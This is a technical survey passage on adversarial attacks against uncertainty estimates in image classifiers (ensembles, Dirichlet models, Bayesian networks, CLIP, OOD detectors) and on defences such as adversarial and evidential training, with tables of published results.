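*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) compared direct and indirect attacks on dropout models that report entropy. The direct attack followed the gradient of the entropy over many passes. The indirect attack used the softmax confidence from a single pass with dropout off. At the largest budget tested, the indirect attack did more damage in three of four comparisons.

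Galil and El-Yaniv got a similar result with SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that decides whether to accept each input. In one version, the error rate among accepted images rose from 0.67 per cent to 7.7 per cent when they attacked this output, and to 8.3 per cent when they attacked the softmax confidence instead. They suspect that softmax confidence gives more direct control over the distance to the decision boundary. An estimator that withstands an attack on its own score may therefore still fail when the attack targets a related score.

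### Overconfidence and underconfidence attacks

Ledda and colleagues distinguish overconfidence attacks from underconfidence attacks, which raise the reported uncertainty U. One formula covers both:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \gamma\, U(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon$$

Setting γ to 1 gives an overconfidence attack, and −1 gives an underconfidence attack. In security terms, an overconfidence attack damages the system's integrity because bad answers pass as good ones, while an underconfidence attack damages its availability because operators start to disregard sound answers.

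Suppose police use a program that estimates crowd size from video. In bad weather the count may be too low, and high uncertainty would normally warn the officers. An overconfidence attack lowers the reported uncertainty, so the officers get no warning. An underconfidence attack on a program that outlines tumours in scans would instead raise the uncertainty and send doctors many reliable outlines to recheck. Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks.

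Ordinary attacks on the label often raise confidence as a side effect, although some researchers had hoped that a high uncertainty score would expose altered images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested such an attack, PGD, on 14 models. With a budget of 2/255, softmax confidence separated original from altered images with an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing. At 8/255 the AUROC was 0.023, so the altered images almost always had the higher confidence. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports the same tendency in CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions. Label attacks lowered the entropy of its predictions on most of 16 datasets.

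### Disturbing confidence without changing any label

Galil and El-Yaniv's Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) alters familiar images, each of which has a correct label. It lowers the model's confidence in its correct answers and raises its confidence in its wrong ones without changing any predicted label. The model's accuracy therefore stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

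ACE computes the gradient of the model's confidence in its predicted label, then moves every pixel value by epsilon in a single step. It moves against the gradient to lower confidence if the prediction is correct, or along it to raise confidence if the prediction is wrong. If the label changes, ACE halves the step and tries again. After 15 failed attempts, it leaves the image unchanged. Most images need only a small change because they don't have to cross a decision boundary.

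Galil and El-Yaniv measure the damage by the error rate that remains when a system answers only its most confident cases. Suppose a model classifies four images, gets three right and is least confident about the wrong one. If the system answers only the most confident one, two or three, it makes no mistakes, and if it answers all four, its error rate is 25 per cent. The average over the four settings is about 6 per cent. If an attacker makes the wrong answer the most confident, the error rates become 100, 50, 33 and 25 per cent, and their average rises to 52 per cent, even though accuracy is still 75 per cent.

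The table shows this average error on ImageNet, in per cent, for five classifiers that use softmax confidence.

| Classifier | No attack | White-box, 0.0005 | White-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 26.9 | 55.5 | 43.7 | 45.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 6.9 | 29.2 | 55.3 | 18.5 | 30.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 | 37.7 | 62.5 | 23.7 | 31.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 6.7 | 26.1 | 52.2 | 21.0 | 36.0 |
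| VGG16 | 8.1 | 36.2 | 57.2 | 20.8 | 29.8 |

With a budget of 0.005, just over one brightness step, the white-box attack ACE almost reversed EfficientNet-B0's ranking of its answers by confidence. The model misclassifies 22.3 per cent of the images. If every mistake had higher confidence than every correct answer, the average error would be 55.8 per cent, and under ACE it reached 55.3 per cent. A user who accepted only the most confident fifth of the model's answers would find that almost all of them were wrong.

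In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the target model's labels and takes the gradients from ten substitute networks. All ten are ResNet-50s, which probably explains why the attack worked best against the ResNet-50. When the target was an ensemble of five ResNet-50s, an attack with a budget of 0.005 raised its average error from 6.4 to 27.9 per cent with ResNet-50 substitutes, and to 18.2 per cent with substitutes of other designs.

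ACE requires the correct label of each image, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge can be hard to obtain at scale. An attacker who starts from OOD images doesn't need labels, because every answer the model gives is wrong and the attack should always raise the confidence.

An attacker who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need substitute networks. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) used Square Attack, a random search that alters square patches of the image. They kept a change only if it moved the confidence in the intended direction and left the predicted label unchanged. These attacks were harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.998 on images from the original Square Attack but 0.78 on images from the overconfidence version.

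Obadinma and colleagues found that lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images with a confidence near 0.9, attacks on a ResNet needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by 0.1 and 36.5 to raise it to about 0.99. The softmax function explains part of the difference. With two classes, going from 0.9 to 0.8 shrinks the gap between the logits by 0.8, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 widens it by 2.4. The difference was much larger for a vision transformer, which took 20 queries for the decrease and 884 for the increase. Arce and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in a Bayesian digit classifier, where raising the entropy of predictions on digits was easier than lowering it on printed letters.

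## Which uncertainty estimators have been fooled, and by how much?

Attacks have made ensembles, distance-based estimators, Dirichlet models and Bayesian networks more confident on unfamiliar inputs. The increase varies widely, partly because researchers used much weaker attacks on some estimators than on others.

### Ensembles and distance-based estimators

Zeng and colleagues compared four kinds of estimator on two tasks. In one, they trained the models on CIFAR-10 and attacked images of house numbers from SVHN. In the other, they trained on MNIST digits and attacked NotMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J in many fonts. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each model rejected at a threshold of 0.9, before the attack and after attacks with three perturbation budgets.

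| Estimator | SVHN, no attack | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.063 | NotMNIST, no attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 90 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 80 | 17 | 12 | 11 |
| DUQ | 100 | 72 | 13 | 4 | 98 | 78 | 48 | 40 |
| DUE | 95 | 81 | 80 | 82 | 69 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain ensemble | 53 | 39 | 59 | 76 | 44 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Ensemble, adversarial training (smaller budget) | 93 | 65 | 48 | 42 | 60 | 44 | 40 | 41 |
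| Ensemble, adversarial training (larger budget) | 98 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 52 | 47 | 57 |

On images of house numbers, with a perturbation budget of 0.016, SNGP's rejection rate fell from 90 to 2 per cent, DUQ's from 100 to 72 per cent, and DUE's from 95 to 81 per cent. SNGP's average entropy dropped from 1.04 to 0.04, so its predictions were almost certain.

The ranking changed on letters. DUE had been the most resistant of the three, but its rejection rate fell from 69 to 1 per cent, while DUQ still rejected 78 per cent. SNGP and DUE both pass their features to a Gaussian process, but each failed badly on the task where the other did better. The ranking also depends on the budget. Doubling it to 0.031 on house numbers cut DUQ's rejection rate from 72 to 13 per cent.

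DUE's strong result on house numbers may reflect a weakness in the attack. Its rejection rate stayed at about 80 per cent as the attack budget grew fourfold, and rose slightly at the end. A larger budget cannot hurt an attacker who uses it well, because every change allowed by the smaller budget is still available. DUE's rejection rate under the best possible attack is therefore at most about 80 per cent, and could be much lower.

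The same reasoning applies more strongly to the plain ensemble. As the attack budget increased, its rejection rate fell from 53 to 39 per cent (Zeng and colleagues give 43 per cent in another table), then rose to 59 and 76 per cent. An attacker with a budget of 0.063 could reuse the images made with 0.016, so the ensemble's true rejection rate at the larger budget is at most 39 per cent.

The rise probably occurred because Zeng and colleagues attacked all their ensembles with a single step. With a large budget, one step can take the image to a region where the original gradient no longer points towards higher confidence. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best budget differs between datasets, which can be true of a single-step attack but not of an ideal one. The plain ensemble was also a poor filter before the attack, accepting 47 per cent of the unaltered house numbers.

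The ensembles with adversarial training did better. Zeng and colleagues trained these networks on familiar images with single-step perturbations, using budgets of 0.016 and 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 and 0.2 for MNIST. The ensemble trained with the larger budget rejected 98 per cent of the unaltered house numbers and 90 per cent of those altered by up to 0.016. These ensembles were also tested only against the single-step attack, which still lowered their rejection rates to 42 and 70 per cent at its largest budget.

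The test images in these experiments were all unfamiliar, so the rejection rates don't measure how many familiar images the same threshold would reject. A model that gave every image a confidence of 0.1 would reject all the house numbers under any attack, but it would be useless because it would reject every familiar image too. Some of the advantage of adversarial training, and of DUQ, may come from lower confidence on all images.

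### Dirichlet models

Kopetzki and colleagues measured performance on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They tested four Dirichlet models, which differ mainly in how they learn to assign evidence:

- PostNet estimates the density of the training data with normalizing flows and assigns little evidence where the density is low.
- PriorNet trains on a set of unrelated images as well as the familiar ones, and learns to give the unrelated ones a flat distribution.
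- DDNet learns to reproduce the spread of predictions in an ensemble.
- EvNet learns from the familiar images alone, by minimising the expected squared error of its probabilities.

The attack lowered the differential entropy of the predicted distribution for the house-number images and left the CIFAR-10 photographs unchanged. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in per cent. Like AUROC, this measures how well the uncertainty separates the two groups, but the score for random guessing depends on the group sizes. The budgets are Euclidean lengths. A length of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-sized image changes each colour value by about 2.3 brightness steps out of 255.

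| Model | No attack | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 60.5 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 18.1 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 40.7 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 72.0 | 20.8 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 58.2 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 21.0 |

The lowest value, 15.4, matches the score of a model that is more certain of every house number than of any CIFAR-10 photograph. This assumes that the photographs are the group to be found and that the test sets are the standard ones, with 10,000 photographs and 26,032 house numbers. Under the same assumptions, guessing scores about 28, so three of the four models were already worse than guessing at a length of 0.5.

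PriorNet was the only one of the four also trained on unrelated images, taken from CIFAR-100, but it had the lowest score before the attack and the extra images gave it no visible protection. The reverse attack was about as effective. When Kopetzki and colleagues altered the familiar photographs to raise their uncertainty, with the same perturbation length of 0.5, and left the house-number images unchanged, the scores fell to between 17.9 and 28.9.

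On a dataset of measurements from electric motors, PostNet's score fell from 74.5 to 32.1 when the attack moved inputs by a length of 0.5, then rose to 99.4 at a length of 4. An attacker who may move an input by 4 may also move it by 0.5, so the best attack at the larger budget would leave PostNet with a score of 32.1 or lower. Kopetzki and colleagues respond to the apparent recovery by suggesting that PostNet's density estimates work better on tables of measurements than on images, and they may be right.

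### Bayesian networks

Carbone, Wicker and colleagues gave a theoretical argument that attacks on Bayesian networks should fail in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020). Real images fill a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, and adversarial perturbations tend to push an image off it. The training data barely constrain how a network behaves just outside this thin part, so the outputs of networks that fit the data equally well can slope in different directions there. Carbone and colleagues proved that in the limit of unlimited data and very large networks, these slopes cancel out when averaged over the distribution of weights. The attacker then has no gradient to follow, even though each network is easy to attack on its own.

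Their experiments seemed to confirm this. On MNIST, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that many researchers treat as the gold standard for Bayesian networks. The network's reported accuracy was 96 per cent under a single-step attack and 97 per cent under PGD with 40 steps.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, accept the theory but dispute the experiments. They examined the published code and found three problems that weakened the attacks:

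- The code applied the softmax function twice. With ten classes, the second softmax confines every probability to between about 0.09 and 0.23, so the attacker's loss hardly responds to changes in the image.
- Very large logits caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to exactly zero for many images.
- The code computed a loss for each sampled network and averaged the gradients. The network's actual prediction is an average over samples, so the attacker should average the predictions first and then compute the loss.

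After these corrections, the HMC network's accuracy was 12 per cent under the single-step attack and 2 per cent under PGD. A second network used variational inference, which approximates the distribution over weights with a simpler one. Its accuracy under PGD fell from a reported 94 per cent to 0.07 per cent. One sign of a problem in the original figures was that PGD, a stronger attack that took 40 steps, had done slightly less damage than the single-step attack.

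Carbone and colleagues focused on accuracy on familiar images, and their theorem covers inputs in the thin region of input space that the training data occupies. For a CIFAR-10 model, a photograph of a house number lies outside that region, so even in the ideal limit the theorem does not rule out an attack that raises the model's confidence on it.

Feng and colleagues also tested this case, using equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. They lowered the uncertainty on the unfamiliar ones with 40 steps of PGD and let each network reject its most uncertain inputs. The score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99 per cent, with every answer on an unfamiliar image counted as wrong. Random rejection scores 50, and the limits of the scale are about 15.3 and 84.7. Feng and colleagues give the limits as 12.5 and 87.5, assuming that accuracy changes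 linearly as the network rejects more images, but it follows a curve.

When distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, three approximate Bayesian methods scored between 77.5 and 80.5 before the attack and between 15.2 and 15.3 after it. The attack therefore made the networks more certain of nearly every house number than of the photographs. The three methods included Monte Carlo dropout and function-space variational inference, which Feng and colleagues described as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates.

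HMC resisted the attack best. With MNIST as the familiar data and clothing as the unfamiliar, its score fell from 84 to 47, while the approximate methods fell to between 15 and 20. A score of 47 is no better than random rejection. HMC is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters, and Feng and colleagues did not run it on CIFAR-10. The attack drew only ten samples from the distribution over weights at each step, and drawing more might have lowered HMC's score further.

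Some reports that Bayesian networks are robust rest on attacks that did not use the Bayesian network's own gradients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) generated adversarial images against an ordinary network and found that Bayesian networks resisted them much better. This result is compatible with the findings of Feng and colleagues, and suggests that these images transfer poorly from ordinary to Bayesian networks. Poor transfer helps only against attackers who cannot obtain the Bayesian network or train a similar one.

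### Large pretrained models and similar-looking data

House numbers are easy to tell apart from photographs of animals and vehicles. Detection is harder when the unfamiliar images resemble the training images, a case known as near-OOD. For example, CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in the same style as CIFAR-10 but of different objects. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports that softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.890 on unaltered house numbers and 0.853 on CIFAR-100 across 14 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

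Large models pretrained on much bigger image collections considerably improved performance on this harder task. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Powerful Near Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, 2022) showed that small, targeted changes to the pixels could still make familiar images look unfamiliar to the detectors, and unfamiliar ones look familiar. This happened when distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 and from images of house numbers. Softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and a detector based on CLIP were all vulnerable.

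Fort found that ensembles of detectors and the relative Mahalanobis distance lost less of their performance than other detectors at a given attack budget, but both remained vulnerable. The relative Mahalanobis distance takes an input's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the training data as a whole. Pretraining gives a model better features for separating unaltered images, but an attacker can still follow the gradient of any score the detector computes from those features.

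### Does rising uncertainty give an attack away?

Uncertainty could still help against ordinary adversarial examples. If altering a familiar image also makes the model less certain, the system can reject the image. Papers from 2025 and 2026 report this drop in certainty.

Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, trained a classifier to recognise grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets in simulated images. They ran each image through the network 100 times with dropout on and measured uncertainty as the variance of the outputs. One grenade image had a variance of 0.222 before any attack. PGD raised it to 2.454 with a budget of 0.02 and to 5.614 with a budget of 0.03, while the predicted label changed to "landmine". A single-step attack raised it to at most 0.555.

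These attacks targeted only the label, and the figures come from a single image. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so Lekhak and colleagues probably measured the variance of the logits. This choice of score matters because logit variance can rise while the model becomes more confident. If an attack tripled every logit in every pass, the variance would increase ninefold and softmax confidence would also rise. Lekhak and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not work against all attacks.

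*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) makes ten altered copies of each image, with changes such as flips and blur, and measures how much an image classifier's predictions and features vary between them. A small Dirichlet model then uses these measurements to label the image as clean or as one of five types of attack. The entropy of the Dirichlet model's output averaged 0.23 on clean images and between 1.12 and 1.45 on attacked ones.

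This entropy measures the detector's uncertainty about the type of attack, not the image classifier's uncertainty about the object in the picture. The attacks again aimed to cause a wrong label, and none targeted the detector's own score. The AUROC of 0.942 against PGD therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or ignores it. Boughdiri and colleagues name adaptive attacks as a remaining risk.

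A label attack can raise or lower uncertainty depending on how far it shifts the logits. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the logit for "cat" is 4 higher than for "dog", which gives "cat" a confidence of 0.98. An attack that shifts the difference by 4.5 toward "dog" just crosses the decision boundary. The label becomes "dog" with a confidence of only 0.62, and a filter would reject the image. If the attack shifts the difference by 10, the model predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.998, higher than its confidence in the original answer. PGD keeps changing the image after the label has changed, because its loss still improves as the wrong class becomes more probable.

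Kopetzki and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images to change the predicted labels, then used differential entropy to separate the attacked images from the originals. With equal numbers of each, guessing scores 50 and a completely reversed ranking scores about 31. DDNet scored 55.8 at a perturbation length of 0.1 and 60.5 at 0.2, so the weakest attacks were slightly detectable. Its score fell to 38.7 at a length of 1 and 31.4 at a length of 4, where the model was more certain of almost every attacked image than of the originals.

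Feng and colleagues found the same difference between weak and strong attacks in Bayesian networks. They mixed original and attacked CIFAR-10 images and scored the networks on the same kind of scale as before. A network with Monte Carlo dropout scored 77 under a single-step attack, partly because it still classified about a quarter of the attacked images correctly. Its score fell to 23 under 40 steps of PGD aimed only at the label, and a further 40 steps aimed at the uncertainty lowered it only to 20. The HMC network on MNIST was again the exception, with scores of 63 and 60, slightly better than random rejection.

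Feng and colleagues also re-examined an influential earlier result. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) had reported that the epistemic uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout helps to detect adversarial photographs of cats and dogs. Here too, the code applied the softmax twice, and it cropped some of the comparison images wrongly. After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

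*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* tested three strong attacks on CLIP, each with 100 steps and a budget of 1/255. They reduced CLIP's average accuracy on 16 datasets from 64 per cent to between 0.5 and 4 per cent. Although the attacks targeted the label rather than the entropy, the entropy of CLIP's predictions also fell on most of the datasets. On those datasets, a filter that rejects high-entropy answers would tend to accept the attacked images more readily than the originals.

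These results mostly contradict the general claim that uncertainty rises under attack. Uncertainty can rise under single-step attacks and attacks that stop near the decision boundary. But strong attacks that aim only to change the label often lower it, and an attacker who knows about the filter can target the uncertainty score directly.

Scores that measure something other than confidence can do better than confidence when the attacker ignores them. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tested a consistency score, which measures how much a prediction changes under six mild alterations such as a 2-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. On the PGD-attacked images where softmax confidence had done worse than guessing, the consistency score reached an AUROC of 0.83 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. Measuring how far the network's internal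 features moved under the same alterations worked better, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.89.

The researchers then gave the attacker knowledge of the detector. On four of the networks, they added a term to the attack that favors inputs whose predictions stay the same under the six alterations. The table shows the results at a budget of 8/255.

| Weight on staying stable | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
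|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the largest weight, the attacked images looked more stable than the originals, so the detector failed completely, but only 9 per cent of these attacks still changed the label. Under this objective, the attacker could fool the classifier or evade the detector but rarely both. The researchers did not try stronger objectives.

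An attacker may not face this trade-off with unfamiliar inputs. In this experiment, the attacker had to move a familiar image across a decision boundary, and predictions near a boundary are easily disturbed. If the model already labels a house number as an airplane, an attacker can keep that label and push the image further from the boundary, which could make the prediction both more confident and more stable. The experiments did not test altered house numbers. On unaltered ones, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.89 for softmax confidence.

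## Is ordinary adversarial training enough?

Developers usually adopt adversarial training to protect a classifier's labels. If it also protected confidence, they would need no separate defence. Ordinary adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, 𝒟 for the labelled training data and L for the classification loss, usually the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. For each training image, the inner part searches for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, typically with PGD. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

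Every image in the formula has a correct label y, so every image is in-distribution. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for being unsure about an OOD image, such as a house number. Any protection on OOD inputs has to generalize from training on in-distribution images.

### The argument that it already protects uncertainty

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), the group behind the stabilising attack, argue in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that adversarially trained models resist attacks on uncertainty without any defence designed for the purpose.

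Their theory covers two classes, A and B. Suppose an image belongs to A with probability z. With unlimited data, ordinary training leads the model to predict exactly z. Now suppose an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct class by β. If the model predicts q for class A, its expected loss is

$$-z\log(q-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-q-\beta)$$

which is smallest at

$$q = z-\beta(2z-1)$$

When an attacker is present, the best prediction moves towards 0.5. With z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the model predicts 0.77 instead of 0.95, and its entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.54. Ledda and colleagues conclude that overconfidence attacks become harder because they start from higher uncertainty. Underconfidence attacks also become harder, because they push images towards the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes harder to reach.

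The conclusion about overconfidence does not follow from the formula alone, because the model is safer only if training also shrinks β, which the theory takes as given. An attacker who can lower B's probability by 0.2 raises A's from 0.77 to 0.97, which is above the correct value of 0.95. The theory also does not cover a house number, which has no correct z. Ledda and colleagues describe their theory as a compass for research and acknowledge that it assumes two classes and a training process that reaches equilibrium.

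### Twenty-three robust classifiers

Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker can move the uncertainty of 23 adversarially trained classifiers. The classifiers, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, came from RobustBench, a public ranking of models by their accuracy under attack. The team attacked 8,000 familiar images from each dataset with 150 steps of PGD, once to lower the model's entropy and once to raise it. The difference between the two resulting entropies is the uncertainty span.

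On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, 14 of the 15 models had average spans between 0.34 and 0.92, out of a possible 2.30. The fifteenth averaged only 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues mark that result as unreliable because the model's design obscures the gradients that PGD needs. On ImageNet, with half the budget, average spans were between 1.35 and 2.27, out of a possible 6.91.

None of the 23 models was undefended, so these figures do not show how much adversarial training helped. The journal version of the paper adds one comparison between an undefended model and an adversarially trained one, in image segmentation. The undefended model had an average span of 2.64 out of 3.04, and the adversarially trained one had 0.25. The two networks also had different architectures, but the training probably explains much of such a large gap.

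Before any attack, 21 of the 23 classifiers were underconfident, meaning that their average confidence was lower than their accuracy. An attack had to raise their confidence by more than this gap to make them overconfident. After the overconfidence attack, only five of the CIFAR-10 models and four of the ImageNet models had become overconfident, but one ImageNet model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 28 percentage points.

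Underconfidence can also make the span look better than it should. A model that always reported a confidence of 0.1 would have a span of zero and rank first. The CIFAR-10 model with the narrowest reliable span classifies 86 per cent of images correctly, but its average confidence is 0.47, about 39 points lower. A filter that used this model's confidence with a threshold of 0.9 would reject more than half of the familiar images.

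A fairer test is whether the entropy still separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Ledda and colleagues ran this test on six of the CIFAR-10 models, attacking only the unfamiliar images, which were either CIFAR-100 photographs of ten new kinds of object or MNIST digits. The table shows the AUROC before and after an overconfidence attack with a budget of 8/255. RobustBench names each model after the first author and year of the paper that introduced it.

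| Model | Average span | New objects, before | After | Digits, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui 2023 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Wang 2023, larger | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Wang 2023, smaller | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gowal 2021 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Rebuffi 2021 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Xu 2023 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

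The AUROC under attack stayed above 0.5 in eleven of the twelve cases. Attacks on undefended models often reverse the ranking almost completely, so adversarial training clearly helped, even though it used no OOD images.

The scores before the attack are less encouraging. Five of the six models separated handwritten digits from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC below 0.8, even though digits look nothing like the animals and vehicles in those photographs. The three models with the narrowest spans did worst. The model with the widest span was by far the best on digits, with or without the attack, but by far the worst on attacked photographs of new objects. A narrow span on familiar images is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will reject unfamiliar ones.

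### The cost on unaltered inputs

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured how the training method affects OOD detection when there is no attack. They combined 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, with 21 OOD detectors. The adversarially trained models included a series with increasing budgets, given here in brightness steps out of 255.

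| Training budget | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC on OOD images | OOD images accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 3.5% | 0.89 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 1.2% | 0.87 | 48% |
| 1 | 72% | 2.8% | 0.86 | 53% |
| 2 | 69% | 4.8% | 0.83 | 59% |
| 4 | 64% | 8.9% | 0.80 | 65% |
| 8 | 55% | 13.3% | 0.71 | 73% |

Detection got worse each time the budget increased. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training compresses the margins between the logits, and that the performance of confidence-based detectors dropped steeply as accuracy fell. Detectors that measure distances between features declined less.

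The decline in AUROC means that familiar images less often received higher confidence than unfamiliar ones. Lower confidence alone cannot explain this, because the AUROC would stay the same if confidence fell for every image without changing their order.

Calibration, however, improved with a very small training budget and got steadily worse with larger ones. The table doesn't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident, but Ledda and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 4, with almost the same accuracy as the one in the table. Its confidence was about 8 points too low, so the growing error is probably underconfidence.

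### A Bayesian network that gained little

Adversarial training does not always produce cautious models. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, trained Bayesian networks on MNIST digits and attacked them in several ways. The attacks could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2. One of them, the entropy attack, altered digits to make the network less certain. The table gives the accuracy and the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct digit. A lower log loss is better, and giving all ten digits the same probability would score 2.30.

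| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Entropy attack | PGD on the label | Log loss, no attack | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% | 89% | 6% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87% | 79% | 14% | 2.82 | 3.24 |
| With random noise added to the training attacks | 96% | 93% | 67% | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| With a mixture of attacks | 97% | 94% | 70% | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The entropy attack harmed the adversarially trained network slightly more than the undefended one. Even without an attack, the adversarially trained network had a worse log loss than a uniform guess, although it classified 87 per cent of the digits correctly. It must therefore have been extremely confident in many of its mistakes, which is the opposite of what Ledda and colleagues' theory predicts.

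This is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because the network barely resisted attacks on its predicted labels either. Arce and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of clean images and images altered in a single step. Adding random noise to the altered images was enough to raise accuracy under PGD from 14 to 67 per cent. Still, the result shows that adversarial training can leave a model with worse uncertainty estimates than before.

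Arce and colleagues also attacked familiar and unfamiliar images together. They raised the entropy of the networks' predictions on digits while trying to change the predicted labels, and lowered the entropy on pictures of clothing. Each network could reject the half of the images it was least certain about. Networks trained on a mixture of attacks, or on attacks generated by a second network, did better at every attack strength than defences that tried to clean the image before classifying it. Because both groups of images were attacked, the test cannot separate the effect of false confidence on clothing from that of lost confidence on digits.

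### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, accept that ordinary adversarial training neglects uncertainty and change the loss. They compared six existing methods and found that higher accuracy under attack often came with a poorer ranking of answers by uncertainty. Their alternative, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), uses a Dirichlet model. For each class k, the network outputs an amount of evidence, and $a_k$ is that amount plus 1. With S as the sum of all the $a_k$, the predicted probability of class k is $a_k/S$. The loss for an image with the correct label y is

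$$-\log\frac{a_y}{S}\;+\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde a)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Dir}(1)\big]\;+\;w\,D\big(\log a,\ \log a^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct class. The second penalises evidence for wrong classes by removing the correct class's evidence and comparing what remains, $\tilde a$, with a flat distribution. The third penalises any difference D between the outputs for the original and the attacked image, where the attack is computed with PGD to make D as large as possible. The constants λ and w set the weight of each penalty.

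If no $\log a_k$ changes by more than ρ, no predicted probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\rho}$, so working with logarithms limits relative changes. For example, when ρ = 0.1, a probability of 0.60 can rise to at most 0.73.

Sournac and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs that were clean, corrupted (for example by noise or blur), or altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that try to change the predicted label. They scored uncertainty by AUGRC, where lower is better. AUGRC is the share of all images that the filter accepts and the classifier gets wrong, averaged over all rejection rates. The table gives both measures in per cent for models trained with the simplest image augmentation. IKL-AT is a recent variant of adversarial training.

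| Method | Accuracy, clean | Attacked | Corrupted | AUGRC, clean | Attacked | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.1 | 51.6 | 76.1 | 2.79 | 12.32 | 5.58 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 56.2 | 76.7 | 3.48 | 11.27 | 6.40 |
| EV-AT | 88.2 | 55.4 | 79.9 | 2.20 | 10.70 | 4.58 |

EV-AT had the best AUGRC in all three conditions, but AUGRC also improves when a classifier simply makes fewer mistakes. With an error rate e, and A as the chance that a correct answer is more certain than a wrong one, it equals

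$$\frac{e^2}{2}+e(1-e)(1-A)$$

Solving for A gives about 0.86 on clean images for EV-AT and 0.87 for ordinary adversarial training, and about 0.97 for both under attack. In this comparison, EV-AT was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training, but its confidence scores were no better at separating correct answers from mistakes. They were better than those of IKL-AT, for which A was 0.81 on clean images and 0.93 under attack.

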